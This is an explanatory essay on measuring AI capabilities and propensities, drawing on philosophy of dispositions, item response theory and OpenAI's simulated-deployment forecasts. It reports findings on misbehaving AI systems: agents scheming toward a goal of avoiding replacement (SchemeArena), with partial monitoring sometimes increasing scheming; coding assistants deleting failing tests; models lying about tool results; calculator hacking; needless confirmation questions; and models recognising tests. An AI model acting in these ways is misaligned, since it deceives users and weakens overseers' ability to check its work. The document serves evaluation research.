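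The two thresholds can also count one plate as fragile but not another that is more likely to break. Suppose we set both thresholds at one half and give every kind of fall the same weight. A plate with a 51% chance of breaking in every fall counts as fragile. Another plate always breaks in 45% of falls and has a 45% chance of breaking in each of the rest. Its overall chance of breaking is about 70%, but it doesn't count as fragile because its chance of breaking reaches one half in only 45% of falls.

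Vetter solves this by counting complete possible histories, in each of which the plate either breaks or doesn't. If we weight each history by its chance, the share in which the plate breaks is the same kind of average as the rate R, but taken over falls instead of situations.

She also objects that "suitable" can mean almost any proportion. A fragile glass might break in 70% of falls. But if fragility is a disposition to break in any situation at all, we also have to count the time the glass spends safely in a cupboard, and it may break in less than 1% of cases. Manley and Wasserman also give the example of a man disposed to become violent in the evening, who does so on about a third of evenings. If the required proportion can range from almost none to almost all, calling something "disposed" to a behavior gives us little idea how often to expect it.

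### How to count infinitely many falls

We can find the proportion of ten falls in which a glass breaks by counting, but counting doesn't work for all possible falls. A glass can fall from infinitely many heights, so there are infinitely many falls in which it breaks and infinitely many in which it doesn't, and we can't divide one infinity by the other. We need a measure, which is a rule that assigns a weight to each range of cases, and different measures can give different proportions.

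Suppose two glasses can fall from any height up to four meters, half the time onto stone and half onto carpet. Glass A breaks on stone from heights above 25 centimeters but never breaks on carpet. Glass B breaks on either surface from heights above 1.8 meters. We could give equal weight to equal ranges of height or to equal ranges of impact speed, which grows with the square root of height.

| | Glass A breaks | Glass B breaks |
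|---|---|---|
| Equal weight to equal ranges of height | 47% | 55% |
| Equal weight to equal ranges of speed | 38% | 33% |

B is more fragile by the first measure and A by the second. If A broke in every fall that breaks B, and in some others, A would break in at least as large a share of falls by any measure. But in many pairs of objects, including this one, each object breaks in some falls that the other survives.

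Manley and Wasserman discuss difficulties with comparing proportions, and Vetter uses percentages only as approximations. There is no generally accepted way to measure these proportions. If we used the falls that glasses have in ordinary homes, moving all the glasses to a house with stone floors would make them more fragile by this measure, even though the glasses hadn't changed.

Language models have the same problem even though the number of possible prompts of a given length is finite. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If we weighted them equally, we would mostly measure how the model responds to gibberish. An evaluator therefore has to choose unequal weights, just as she has to choose a reference class.

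### What "can" requires

A concrete block is breakable because there is at least one way to break it, even though it isn't fragile. Standard theories treat "can" as a claim about possibility. "The block can break" is true if the block breaks in at least one relevant possible case, and the context determines which cases are relevant. For example, a pianist on a train can play the piano if the relevant cases include ones where she has a piano, but not if they include only ones where she is on the train without one.

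This resembles the contrast between the maximum M and the rate R, since "can" requires one suitable case and "disposed to" requires a proportion.

Vetter thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. She suggests that we stop tying each disposition to a stimulus and say that a glass is disposed to break, without adding "if someone drops it". The required proportion can then be low for every disposition, so being disposed to do something comes close to having a real possibility of doing it. In her later work, she treats both abilities and dispositions as potentialities, which come in degrees. The block and the glass both have the potential to break, but the glass has it to a higher degree. We call something fragile when the degree is high enough for the context. Vetter compares her approach to Aristotle's account of *dynamis* (power or potential).

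Vetter's approach explains why "breakable" and "fragile" seem closely related. It still needs a way to decide which of two things has a potential to a higher degree, and deciding by counting cases would again require a measure. She also acknowledges that it is unclear how to treat statements that mention a trigger, such as "he is disposed to sneeze when near flowers".

### Harding and Sharadin on model capabilities

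Harding and Sharadin apply this debate to machine learning models. They distinguish queries, such as the pairs of numbers in an addition test, from background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the sampling method. They think most researchers assume that a model can add if it reliably gives the right sum under at least one set of background conditions.

They object that a model can be reliably right by coincidence. They imagine Kevin, who consistently tells Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorized the labels, or he may be picking out the vases in worse condition, which all happen to be forgeries. They also mention a real case, in which researchers testing causal reasoning found that GPT-4 had largely memorized one of the public datasets.

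They therefore add a condition about trying. A model can add if, under some background conditions, it reliably gives the right sum across queries whenever its output is best explained as an attempt to add. They don't claim that a model tries in the way a person does. They suggest testing for an attempt by changing the input. An attempt to add 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but it will still answer 57 when the numbers change. This test also excludes prompts that contain the solution for the model to copy.

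In their procedure, the evaluator discards outputs that aren't attempts and checks how often the rest succeed. Let t(x) be the chance that the model attempts the task in situation x, and s(x) the chance that an attempt succeeds. If only attempts can count as successes, then

p(x) = t(x) · s(x).

Suppose a model used to attempt every request for a phishing email and wrote a convincing one 90% of the time. After safety training, it attempts only 1% of these requests. If 90% of its attempts still succeed, s(x) stays at 90%, but its success rate across all requests falls from 90% to 0.9%. Harding and Sharadin think training on human feedback often makes attempts rarer without making them worse. They suggest separately measuring a model's propensity to try.

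Discarding failures to try can also exaggerate what a model can do. If a model attempts only the ten easiest of 100 problems and solves them all, its success rate on attempts is 100%, although it might fail the other 90. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts. They also acknowledge a difficulty when training has stopped a model from ever attempting something. We would probably say the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

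### One setup, many problems

Harding and Sharadin's account requires only one good set of background conditions, but in those conditions the model has to succeed reliably across queries. In symbols, with B for the background conditions, q for a query and v(q) for its weight, the figure to look at is

max over B of Σ v(q) · s(B, q).

The maximum is the highest weighted average over problems that any setup produces. Suppose an evaluator tries two prompts on a test of sums with short and long numbers, and the model attempts every sum.

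| | Short sums | Long sums | Average if 95% are short | Average if half are short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 99% | 20% | 95% | 60% |
| Prompt 2 | 95% | 70% | 94% | 83% |
| **Best prompt** | | | **95%** | **83%** |

If "reliably" means at least 90% of the time, the model can add under one weighting but not the other. Reweighting can therefore change a capability estimate when the capability covers a whole kind of task. M didn't change in the coding example because it came from a single situation. "Can this model prove this theorem?" also concerns a single problem, so there is nothing to weight.

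### When luck becomes an ability

Even with a single problem, one success may not be enough for an ability. Suppose someone guesses the code of a four-digit lock on the first try. It was possible for him to open the lock, since he did, but we wouldn't say he knows how to open locks or rely on him to open the next one. If one success in some possible case were enough, anyone who could turn the dials would have the ability to open any such lock on the first try.

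Two recent machine learning papers add reliability conditions for similar reasons. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of a problem only if its chance of solving it is above some threshold, to exclude lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the model's answer. Since the first condition covers only one problem at a time, a model could meet it by memorizing a solution and still fail the similar problems that the second would include.

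If the man with the lock has all day, he can try all 10,000 codes in 14 hours, at five seconds each. He can reliably open any lock of this kind, even though each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The ability comes from the whole procedure, which includes a lock that opens when the code is correct and allows unlimited attempts. If the lock jammed after three wrong codes, he would succeed only 0.03% of the time.

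Pass@k describes the same kind of procedure. With a good verifier and enough attempts, a model can reliably solve a problem that it rarely solves in one attempt. But one success in 149 attempts doesn't show that the procedure is reliable, because a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in about 14% of sets of 149 attempts.

Abilities and dispositions both require some regularity in behavior, so one case isn't enough to establish an ability. When estimating an ability, the evaluator may choose the setup and budget that make success most regular, but when estimating a propensity, she has to weight situations according to her reference distribution.

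How regularly a system must do something to count as able to do it depends on why someone is asking. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be enough to cause concern.

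## Measuring a propensity as a function of the situation

The share of falls in which a glass would break depends on how much weight we give each kind of fall. We can avoid choosing weights by dropping many identical glasses from increasing heights and recording how often they break at each height. This gives a curve instead of a percentage, and the curve stays the same if the owner moves the glasses to a higher shelf. Voudouris and colleagues propose measuring the dispositions of AI models in the same way.

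### A probability for each set of conditions

In their account, a capability varies with a task's demands, the features that make it harder, such as the number of steps in a calculation. A propensity varies with incentives, the features that make a behavior more or less attractive. These might include how urgently a user asks, or whether anyone seems to be monitoring the conversation. In both cases the evaluator estimates

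p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behavior v given the measured features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. The elicitation probability p(x) concerns one exact input, while this probability covers every input with the same measured features.

Voudouris and colleagues explain their objection to benchmark averages with a cup of tea. In their example, people with no theory of heat dip various things into the tea, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and their own hands. They count how often the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts or somebody flinches. Five of eight tests are positive, so they conclude that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score also depends on which objects they happened to have.

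A score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same weakness. We can't tell from the score whether the model fails on long calculations, on abstract problems or on something else, so we can't predict how it will do on other kinds of problems.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each test-taker. Voudouris and colleagues object to using it without a theory of what makes tasks hard. Without one, a task counts as difficult only because many models failed it. Its difficulty can change when evaluators add a stronger model to the comparison, and nobody can calculate a new task's difficulty before models have attempted it.

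They also reject red teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, as a way to measure propensities. Red teaming covers only a tiny region of possible situations, and a list of successful attacks doesn't show how sharply behavior changes with the incentive, or how close the model came to misbehaving when an attack failed.

Both kinds of test still have uses despite these objections. An operator whose tasks resemble the benchmark can use the average as a forecast, and Voudouris and colleagues accept that both kinds of result help with engineering. They object to treating the results as measurements of a property that the model keeps in other conditions.

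### The four steps

Suppose the operator of the coding assistant wants to know how pressure affects its tendency to delete failing tests. She first has to define the system, since a product that blocks deletions has a different deletion rate from the model inside it. The system is especially hard to define in studies where people use AI to attempt something dangerous, because their skill and motivation may affect the result more than the AI does.

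Next, she needs a hypothesis about which features cause deletions. She might suspect short deadlines, instructions that stress a clean report, and the absence of a human reviewer.

Before testing the model, she turns each feature into a scale. For deadlines, she could divide the time allowed by the time an experienced programmer would need. She has to define the scale independently of the model's behavior. If "high pressure" meant whatever wording made the assistant delete tests, the claim that deletions rise with pressure would be true by definition.

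Finally, she varies the features, samples many responses at each setting and fits a curve. With several features, the result is a surface.

Voudouris and colleagues sketch two applications but report no measurements. In the first, on arithmetic, they would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. An evaluator could then report the largest number of steps at which the model still succeeds reliably. The second would count instances of disallowed advice, although they call it a measure of honesty. They would vary the user's moral justification, apparent need and signs of oversight.

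METR's time horizon already uses a curve of this type for capabilities, with human working time as the demand. Human working time meets the third step's requirement because it is independent of AI performance, but Fithian's reanalysis showed that it only unevenly tracks how hard a task is for a model.

A curve might also help with behavior that is too dangerous to test directly. Engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it, and Voudouris and colleagues hope that evaluators can extrapolate from harmless tasks in a similar way. Such estimates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose a behavior appears in 1%, 2% and 4% of responses at pressure levels 1, 2 and 3. These measurements are compatible with a rate of 25% at level 6, if the odds keep doubling, or 4%, if the effect levels off after level 3.

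Justifying one shape over the other requires a theory of what drives the behavior, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that AI evaluation has no mature theory of this kind. They reply that early thermometer makers had wrong theories of heat but still made progress because they stated their assumptions and revised them.

### Four features of scheming

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separately varies several features of the situation to study scheming, the secret pursuit of a goal that conflicts with the assigned task. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent a harmless job that it can do honestly. The researchers change whether the agent also has a long-term goal (such as avoiding replacement), whether it faces pressure, how many hints it gets about pursuing the goal, and whether anyone monitors its actions or its reasoning.

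Across five agents, an explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most. Monitoring had mixed effects, and in several closed models, monitoring only the actions made scheming more common. Ruan and colleagues suggest that these agents treated partial oversight as an obstacle to plan around. An evaluator who assumed that more oversight always reduces scheming would have fitted the wrong curve.

The way they chose the scenarios may exaggerate the main result, the effect of removing the goal. They ran candidate scenarios with a goal and a light hint, and kept only those in which at least one of four models schemed. Because of this selection bias, scheming would probably be rarer in a second run of those scenarios even if nothing changed.

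The hints also make it hard to separate demands from incentives. A detailed hint both encourages the agent to scheme and makes scheming easier. Similarly, a short deadline makes an honest fix harder for the coding assistant and a shortcut more tempting. The evaluator can still plot how often the behavior occurs at each setting, but she can't tell from that plot how much of the change comes from ability and how much from inclination.

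### Too little and too much

Unlike greater ability, a stronger propensity, such as more caution, can make a model worse at a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each task by a range of propensity levels that allow success.

Their starting point is the standard ability model from item response theory,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

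Here θ is the model's ability, b the task's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. For a propensity, θ can be too low or too high, so the task has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)).

The first curve is near zero when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is near zero when it has too much. The remaining terms are a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)², where r is half the width of the band. These terms make success certain in the middle of the band and roughly 50% likely at each limit.

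Without this correction, a narrow band would lower even the best possible chance of success. Suppose a model that likes red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can like red much more and still choose correctly. The band is narrower in the first case, but a model with no color preference should succeed in both.

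One of the risk items offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The best choice is the guaranteed $500. On a scale from −3 (extreme risk seeking) to +3 (extreme caution), the item's band runs from −1 to +3, so r is 2. With a = 1, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08. A neutral model has θ = 0, so its chance of success is 1.08 × 0.84 × 0.99, or about 90%.

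| Propensity θ | Success with the band −1 to +3 | Success with no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4% | 12% |
| −1 | 54% | 50% |
| 0 | 90% | 73% |
| +1 | 100% | 88% |
| +3 | 54% | 98% |

As u grows, the second curve and A both approach 1, and a′ approaches a. This leaves σ(a(θ − l)), the standard ability model, which gives the last column.

In the bottom row, the last column is more believable for this item. An extremely cautious model has no reason to turn down a guaranteed $500, yet under the band, its chance of accepting is only 54%. The annotation scale stops at +3, so an upper limit of +3 may mean that no amount of caution would hurt. An evaluator who treats +3 as a real limit will predict failures that wouldn't occur.

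### Shifting twelve models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of speaking confidently about things one doesn't know. They wrote 1,412 easy multiple-choice items, and GPT-4.1 used a written rubric to assign each one a band. The twelve models were GPT-4o, o1 and ten open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families.

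Each model answered the items with no system prompt and with seven different ones, which requested levels of bias ranging from extreme in one direction to extreme in the other. The researchers then found the value of θ that best explained each set of answers. The correlation between the requested and estimated levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity.

Eight of the eleven exceptions concerned introversion. With the most extreme prompt toward introversion, the Nemotron model's estimate was +2.74, close to the sociable end of the scale. Llama 3.2, a small 3-billion-parameter model, had a risk estimate of −2.79 without any prompt, which rose only to −0.27 when it was told to seek risk unconditionally. A taste for risk does not easily explain these estimates. The model may have been bad at comparing the offers, even though the researchers had tried to make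 the items easy.

Most of the high correlations show that models follow instructions about which option to prefer, not that a model has one fixed θ. A new system prompt is a new situation, and the estimate of θ changed when the prompt did. An evaluator who wants to predict how a deployed product will behave therefore has to estimate θ with that product's own prompt.

The next experiment tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. The researchers trained a statistical predictor to guess whether a model would handle each of 360 questions correctly, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average score was between 0.67 and 0.69 when the predictor used annotations of the abilities each question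 requires. Adding the ultracrepidarianism band raised it by a little under 0.02.

On six existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions, adding propensity bands made no clear difference to the predictor's score (+0.0015) when it had already seen other questions from the same benchmark. On benchmarks it hadn't seen, which is a harder and more useful test, the score rose slightly, by 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

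Romero-Alvarado and colleagues claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behavior on held-out tasks. Their experiments don't test that directly, because the predictor received the questions' bands, not the model's estimated θ. They show that the bands contain useful information about the questions. A direct test would estimate θ on one set of items, use it in the formula to predict success rates on another set, and compare those predictions with the results.

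### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, a team that includes some of the same researchers released rubrics and items for many more propensities, 28 in total, including risk aversion, need for power, altruism and conformity (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). GPT-4o generated 8,376 items, each meant to separate two neighboring levels on the scale from −3 to +3. GPT-5.1 then assigned every item a band without seeing the intended band.

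GPT-5.1 assigned exactly the intended band to 30.5% of the items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. Every intended band runs from one end of the scale to one of three stopping points, and all six possible bands are equally common. A rater that recognized only which end was biased, and always chose the middle stopping point, would do better on both counts, matching exactly on 33% of the items and coming within one level on all of them. However, the breakdown by band suggests that GPT-5.1 could distinguish the finer levels to some degree.

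The check also tests only whether two language models read the rubrics similarly. Romero and colleagues say that they haven't estimated any AI system's propensity and that there is no ground truth for the bands. They also haven't shown that the 28 traits are distinct in AI systems. For example, they separate need for power from power as a value because psychologists do.

### If-then patterns in people

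The two-sided model gives a system one location on each scale. Psychologists who define a trait as a person's average behavior similarly give each person one location, and treat the variation between situations as error. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued that some of this variation is a stable part of personality. They described it with if-then patterns, such as "if A, she does X, but if B, she does Y".

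They compared averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but meteorologists who studied only such averages would learn little about what makes the weather change.

Their evidence came from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded behavior such as verbal aggression in five situations: when a peer teased the child, when a peer approached in a friendly way, and when an adult praised the child, warned them or gave them a time-out. The researchers compared each child's behavior in each situation with what was normal for the group, then checked whether the child's pattern was similar in two separate sets of observations.

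Child 9 was far more aggressive than the other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. The correlation between this child's two patterns was 0.89, and for Child 28 it was 0.49. If the patterns were only noise, such correlations should average zero. With only two children and five points per correlation, these results can illustrate the idea but can't establish it.

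Mischel and Shoda also had to choose which features of a situation to use. Earlier studies had sorted situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. Mischel and Shoda's team instead asked children and staff to describe others at the camp and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether the interaction was positive or negative and whether the other person was an adult or a child. AI evaluators could similarly ask operators under what conditions a model misbehaves before deciding what to vary.

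A model may also be cautious with money and reckless with code, so a single θ for risk would not describe its behavior in either domain. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) applies a related framework from personality psychology to language models. It looks for internal features associated with a trait and traces their effect on behavior across situations.

### Where the weights come back

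A curve doesn't depend on how common each level of pressure is, but it can depend on everything the evaluator didn't vary. If z stands for the measured features, the height of the curve at z is

C(z) = Σ w(x given z) · p(x), over all situations x with features z.

Measuring a propensity at each level of a feature still requires weighting the situations within that level. Some features are also easy to miss. For example, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) predicts that pressure makes a model more impatient, and that the same wording has a stronger effect as a follow-up in a conversation than in a fresh one. The researchers added this comparison only after a small pilot.

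Suppose the coding assistant deletes tests in 2% of high-pressure tasks when the pressure comes in the first message and in 38% when it comes later. An evaluator who uses equal numbers of each kind, without recording which is which, reports 20% for high pressure. If 90% of an operator's high-pressure tasks have the pressure in the first message, the correct figure for that operator is 5.6%.

The evaluator can add the timing as another feature, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six features with five levels each give 15,625 combinations, and 50 responses to each would require over 780,000 runs. She can test far fewer if she assumes that the features act independently, but then she may miss a combination that leads to much worse behavior than the features' separate effects would suggest.

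Even a perfect curve is not enough to decide which model an operator should use. The table compares two invented assistants at three levels of pressure and gives the mix of tasks for each of two operators.

| Pressure | Assistant X deletes tests | Assistant Y deletes tests | First operator's tasks | Second operator's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1% | 95% | 50% |
| Moderate | 1% | 2% | 4% | 30% |
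| High | 20% | 4% | 1% | 20% |

The first operator should expect deletions in 0.34% of tasks with X and 1.07% with Y. The second should expect 4.35% with X and 1.9% with Y. Both can use the same curves, which is an advantage over a single published rate, but each has to supply its own weights.

If one assistant's curve were lower at every level of pressure, both operators could choose it without knowing what share of their tasks falls at each level, as long as no unmeasured feature changed the order. A regulator could also avoid using the shares by requiring a rate below 5% at every level. She would have to decide how extreme the highest level should be, and X would fail even for an operator whose customers never apply that much pressure. If she wants to limit the total number of deletions instead, she needs the shares, because a million tasks with X produce about 3,350 deletions for the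 first operator and 43,500 for the second.

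## Weighting rates by real use

The two operators in the last example can estimate their weights from their own records. If 100 of the 10,000 tasks customers sent last month came with high pressure, that condition gets a weight of 1%. An operator who does this for every kind of task has an estimate of her deployment distribution.

The argument for deployment weights is that they match the decision about whether to release a model. John Smith could not tell from the statistics which class to use, but someone making a release decision has a more definite question, because the consequences of the release are whatever the model does in the tasks it then receives. The rate under deployment weights, multiplied by the number of tasks, gives the expected number of incidents, and rates under other weights generally don't.

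Sampling real tasks also covers situations that an evaluator writing her own test prompts wouldn't think of. A large random sample will include most of them, in roughly the right proportions.

Before release, a new model has no users and so no tasks to sample, but its developer has records of people's conversations with the previous model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses those conversations. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next reply. In symbols, the forecast is

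R = Σ w_old(x) · p_new(x),

where x is a conversation opening, the old model's traffic supplies the weights and the new model supplies the elicitation probabilities. Each opening gets only one reply, which is efficient when millions of other openings are available.

An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, write a grader prompt for each and freeze the graders. The forecast for each behavior is the share of replies that its grader flags. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

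The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before its release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome, but they came too late to inform the release.

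### How good the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

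Three of the baseline's six misses on large changes concerned extremism. No model failed any of the baseline's extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 large changes right and the baseline got 7. But the simulation also works for behaviors that have no test set of their own. It got 84% of the large changes right across all the tracked categories.

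The actual rates are harder to forecast. The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
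| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast succeeded in the first row, where it was off by only 4% even though lying about tools became three times as common. It was furthest off in the last row, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was for this behavior to become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

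Over all 20 categories, the forecasts did no better than assuming that every GPT-5.2 rate would stay the same. They scored better in 11 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that the forecasts were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors the forecasts, because it selects the categories where the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The forecasts were closer in only three of the other nine categories.

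The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over three releases. This is limited evidence that the forecasts are good, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecasts' correlation with the real rates is about 0.88, compared with about 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates.

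The simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this result as confirmation.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people start different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on openings from its own traffic. Any gap between that run and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the simulated environment or from chance, because the model and the source of the openings are the same. The gap between that run and the forecast comes from the openings.

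Suppose a behavior has a real rate of 40 per 100,000. The simulation gives 20 with the new model's own openings and 25 with the old model's. The environment makes the estimate too low by a factor of 2, and the old openings raise it by a factor of 1.25. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 25 is too low by a factor of 1.6.

In the real data, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this difference.

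Some environment errors affect old and new models alike, and comparing simulations of the two models removes much of the resulting bias. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4. The real rate rose to 63.4, so the forecast has the wrong direction, but it is much closer than the simulated 36.5.

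OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports its forecasts this way, as a change from one simulation to another. It predicted that with GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The check on the environment used GPT-5.5 on its own openings and gave a median error factor of only 1.2. But this check covered disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether the calculator hacking problem is gone.

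According to the same document, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer that keeps improving its method also has to keep the old version running, so that it can check its forecasts after release and be held accountable for them.

### Whether the model notices

Replayed conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For ordinary tests, including coding benchmarks, mathematics problems and scheming scenarios, the rate was between 99% and 100%. The format often made these tests recognizable, for example when the prompt read like an exam question.

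This works less well for agents. A chat reply may need only the conversation, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and calls other services, and most of these have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tool responses. When the simulator had only basic information, a judge model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services.

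OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The judge picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was fairly realistic. But the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original ones. Astra produced the simulated sessions and other models produced the originals, so part of the difference may come from Astra itself.

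### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample a company's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The rates estimated from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

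That average loss is modest for data two or three years old, but the errors differ greatly between categories. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran the comparison on a slightly larger set of models. For the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. These are raw ratios, which become enormous when one of the rates is close to zero. About two thirds of the conversations they used have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

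Public data may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll used a judge model to check for any misaligned behavior in 15 models' replies to 10,000 everyday prompts from WildChat. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke misbehavior. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll can't say whether everyday failures predict serious ones or whether ordinary failures also account for most of the Petri score. Either way, these models seem to compare similarly under both weightings. This doesn't always hold, since pressure changed the order of the models in PropensityBench.

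### Correcting a skewed test set

An evaluator who has a skewed test set and knows the real proportions can adjust her results with importance sampling, the technique mentioned earlier. If w(x) is the share of a kind of request in real use and q(x) its share in the test, each test prompt gets the importance weight

ω = w(x) / q(x).

With g equal to 1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one, the estimated rate is

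R ≈ Σ ω · g / Σ ω, over all the test prompts.

Suppose sensitive requests make up 1% of real use and half of a test with 1,000 prompts.

| | Ordinary requests | Sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 99% | 1% |
| Test prompts | 500 | 500 |
| Importance weight of each | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Bad replies | 0 | 100 |

The raw rate is 10%. After weighting, the 100 bad replies count as 2 out of 1,000, so the estimated rate in real use is 0.2%.

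Unequal weights usually cost precision. The standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ ω)² / Σ ω²,

which equals the number of prompts when all the weights are the same. Here it is 1,000,000 / 1,960, or about 510. For a behavior that is equally common in both groups, the skewed test is only as precise as 510 requests drawn at random from real use.

For a behavior that occurs only in sensitive requests, the skewed test is much better than this figure suggests. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about ten sensitive ones and perhaps two bad replies, far too few for a good estimate. But the evaluator has to know that ordinary requests are safe. If 500 ordinary prompts produce no bad replies, the true rate for ordinary requests could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, ordinary requests would add three times as much to the overall rate as sensitive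 ones do.

Reweighting an old data set to match new uses can reduce precision far more. If 10 of 1,000 old prompts involve agents but half of current use does, each of those 10 prompts gets a weight of 50 and every other prompt gets about 0.5, which reduces the effective sample size to about 40. If none of the old prompts involve agents, reweighting cannot correct the estimate.

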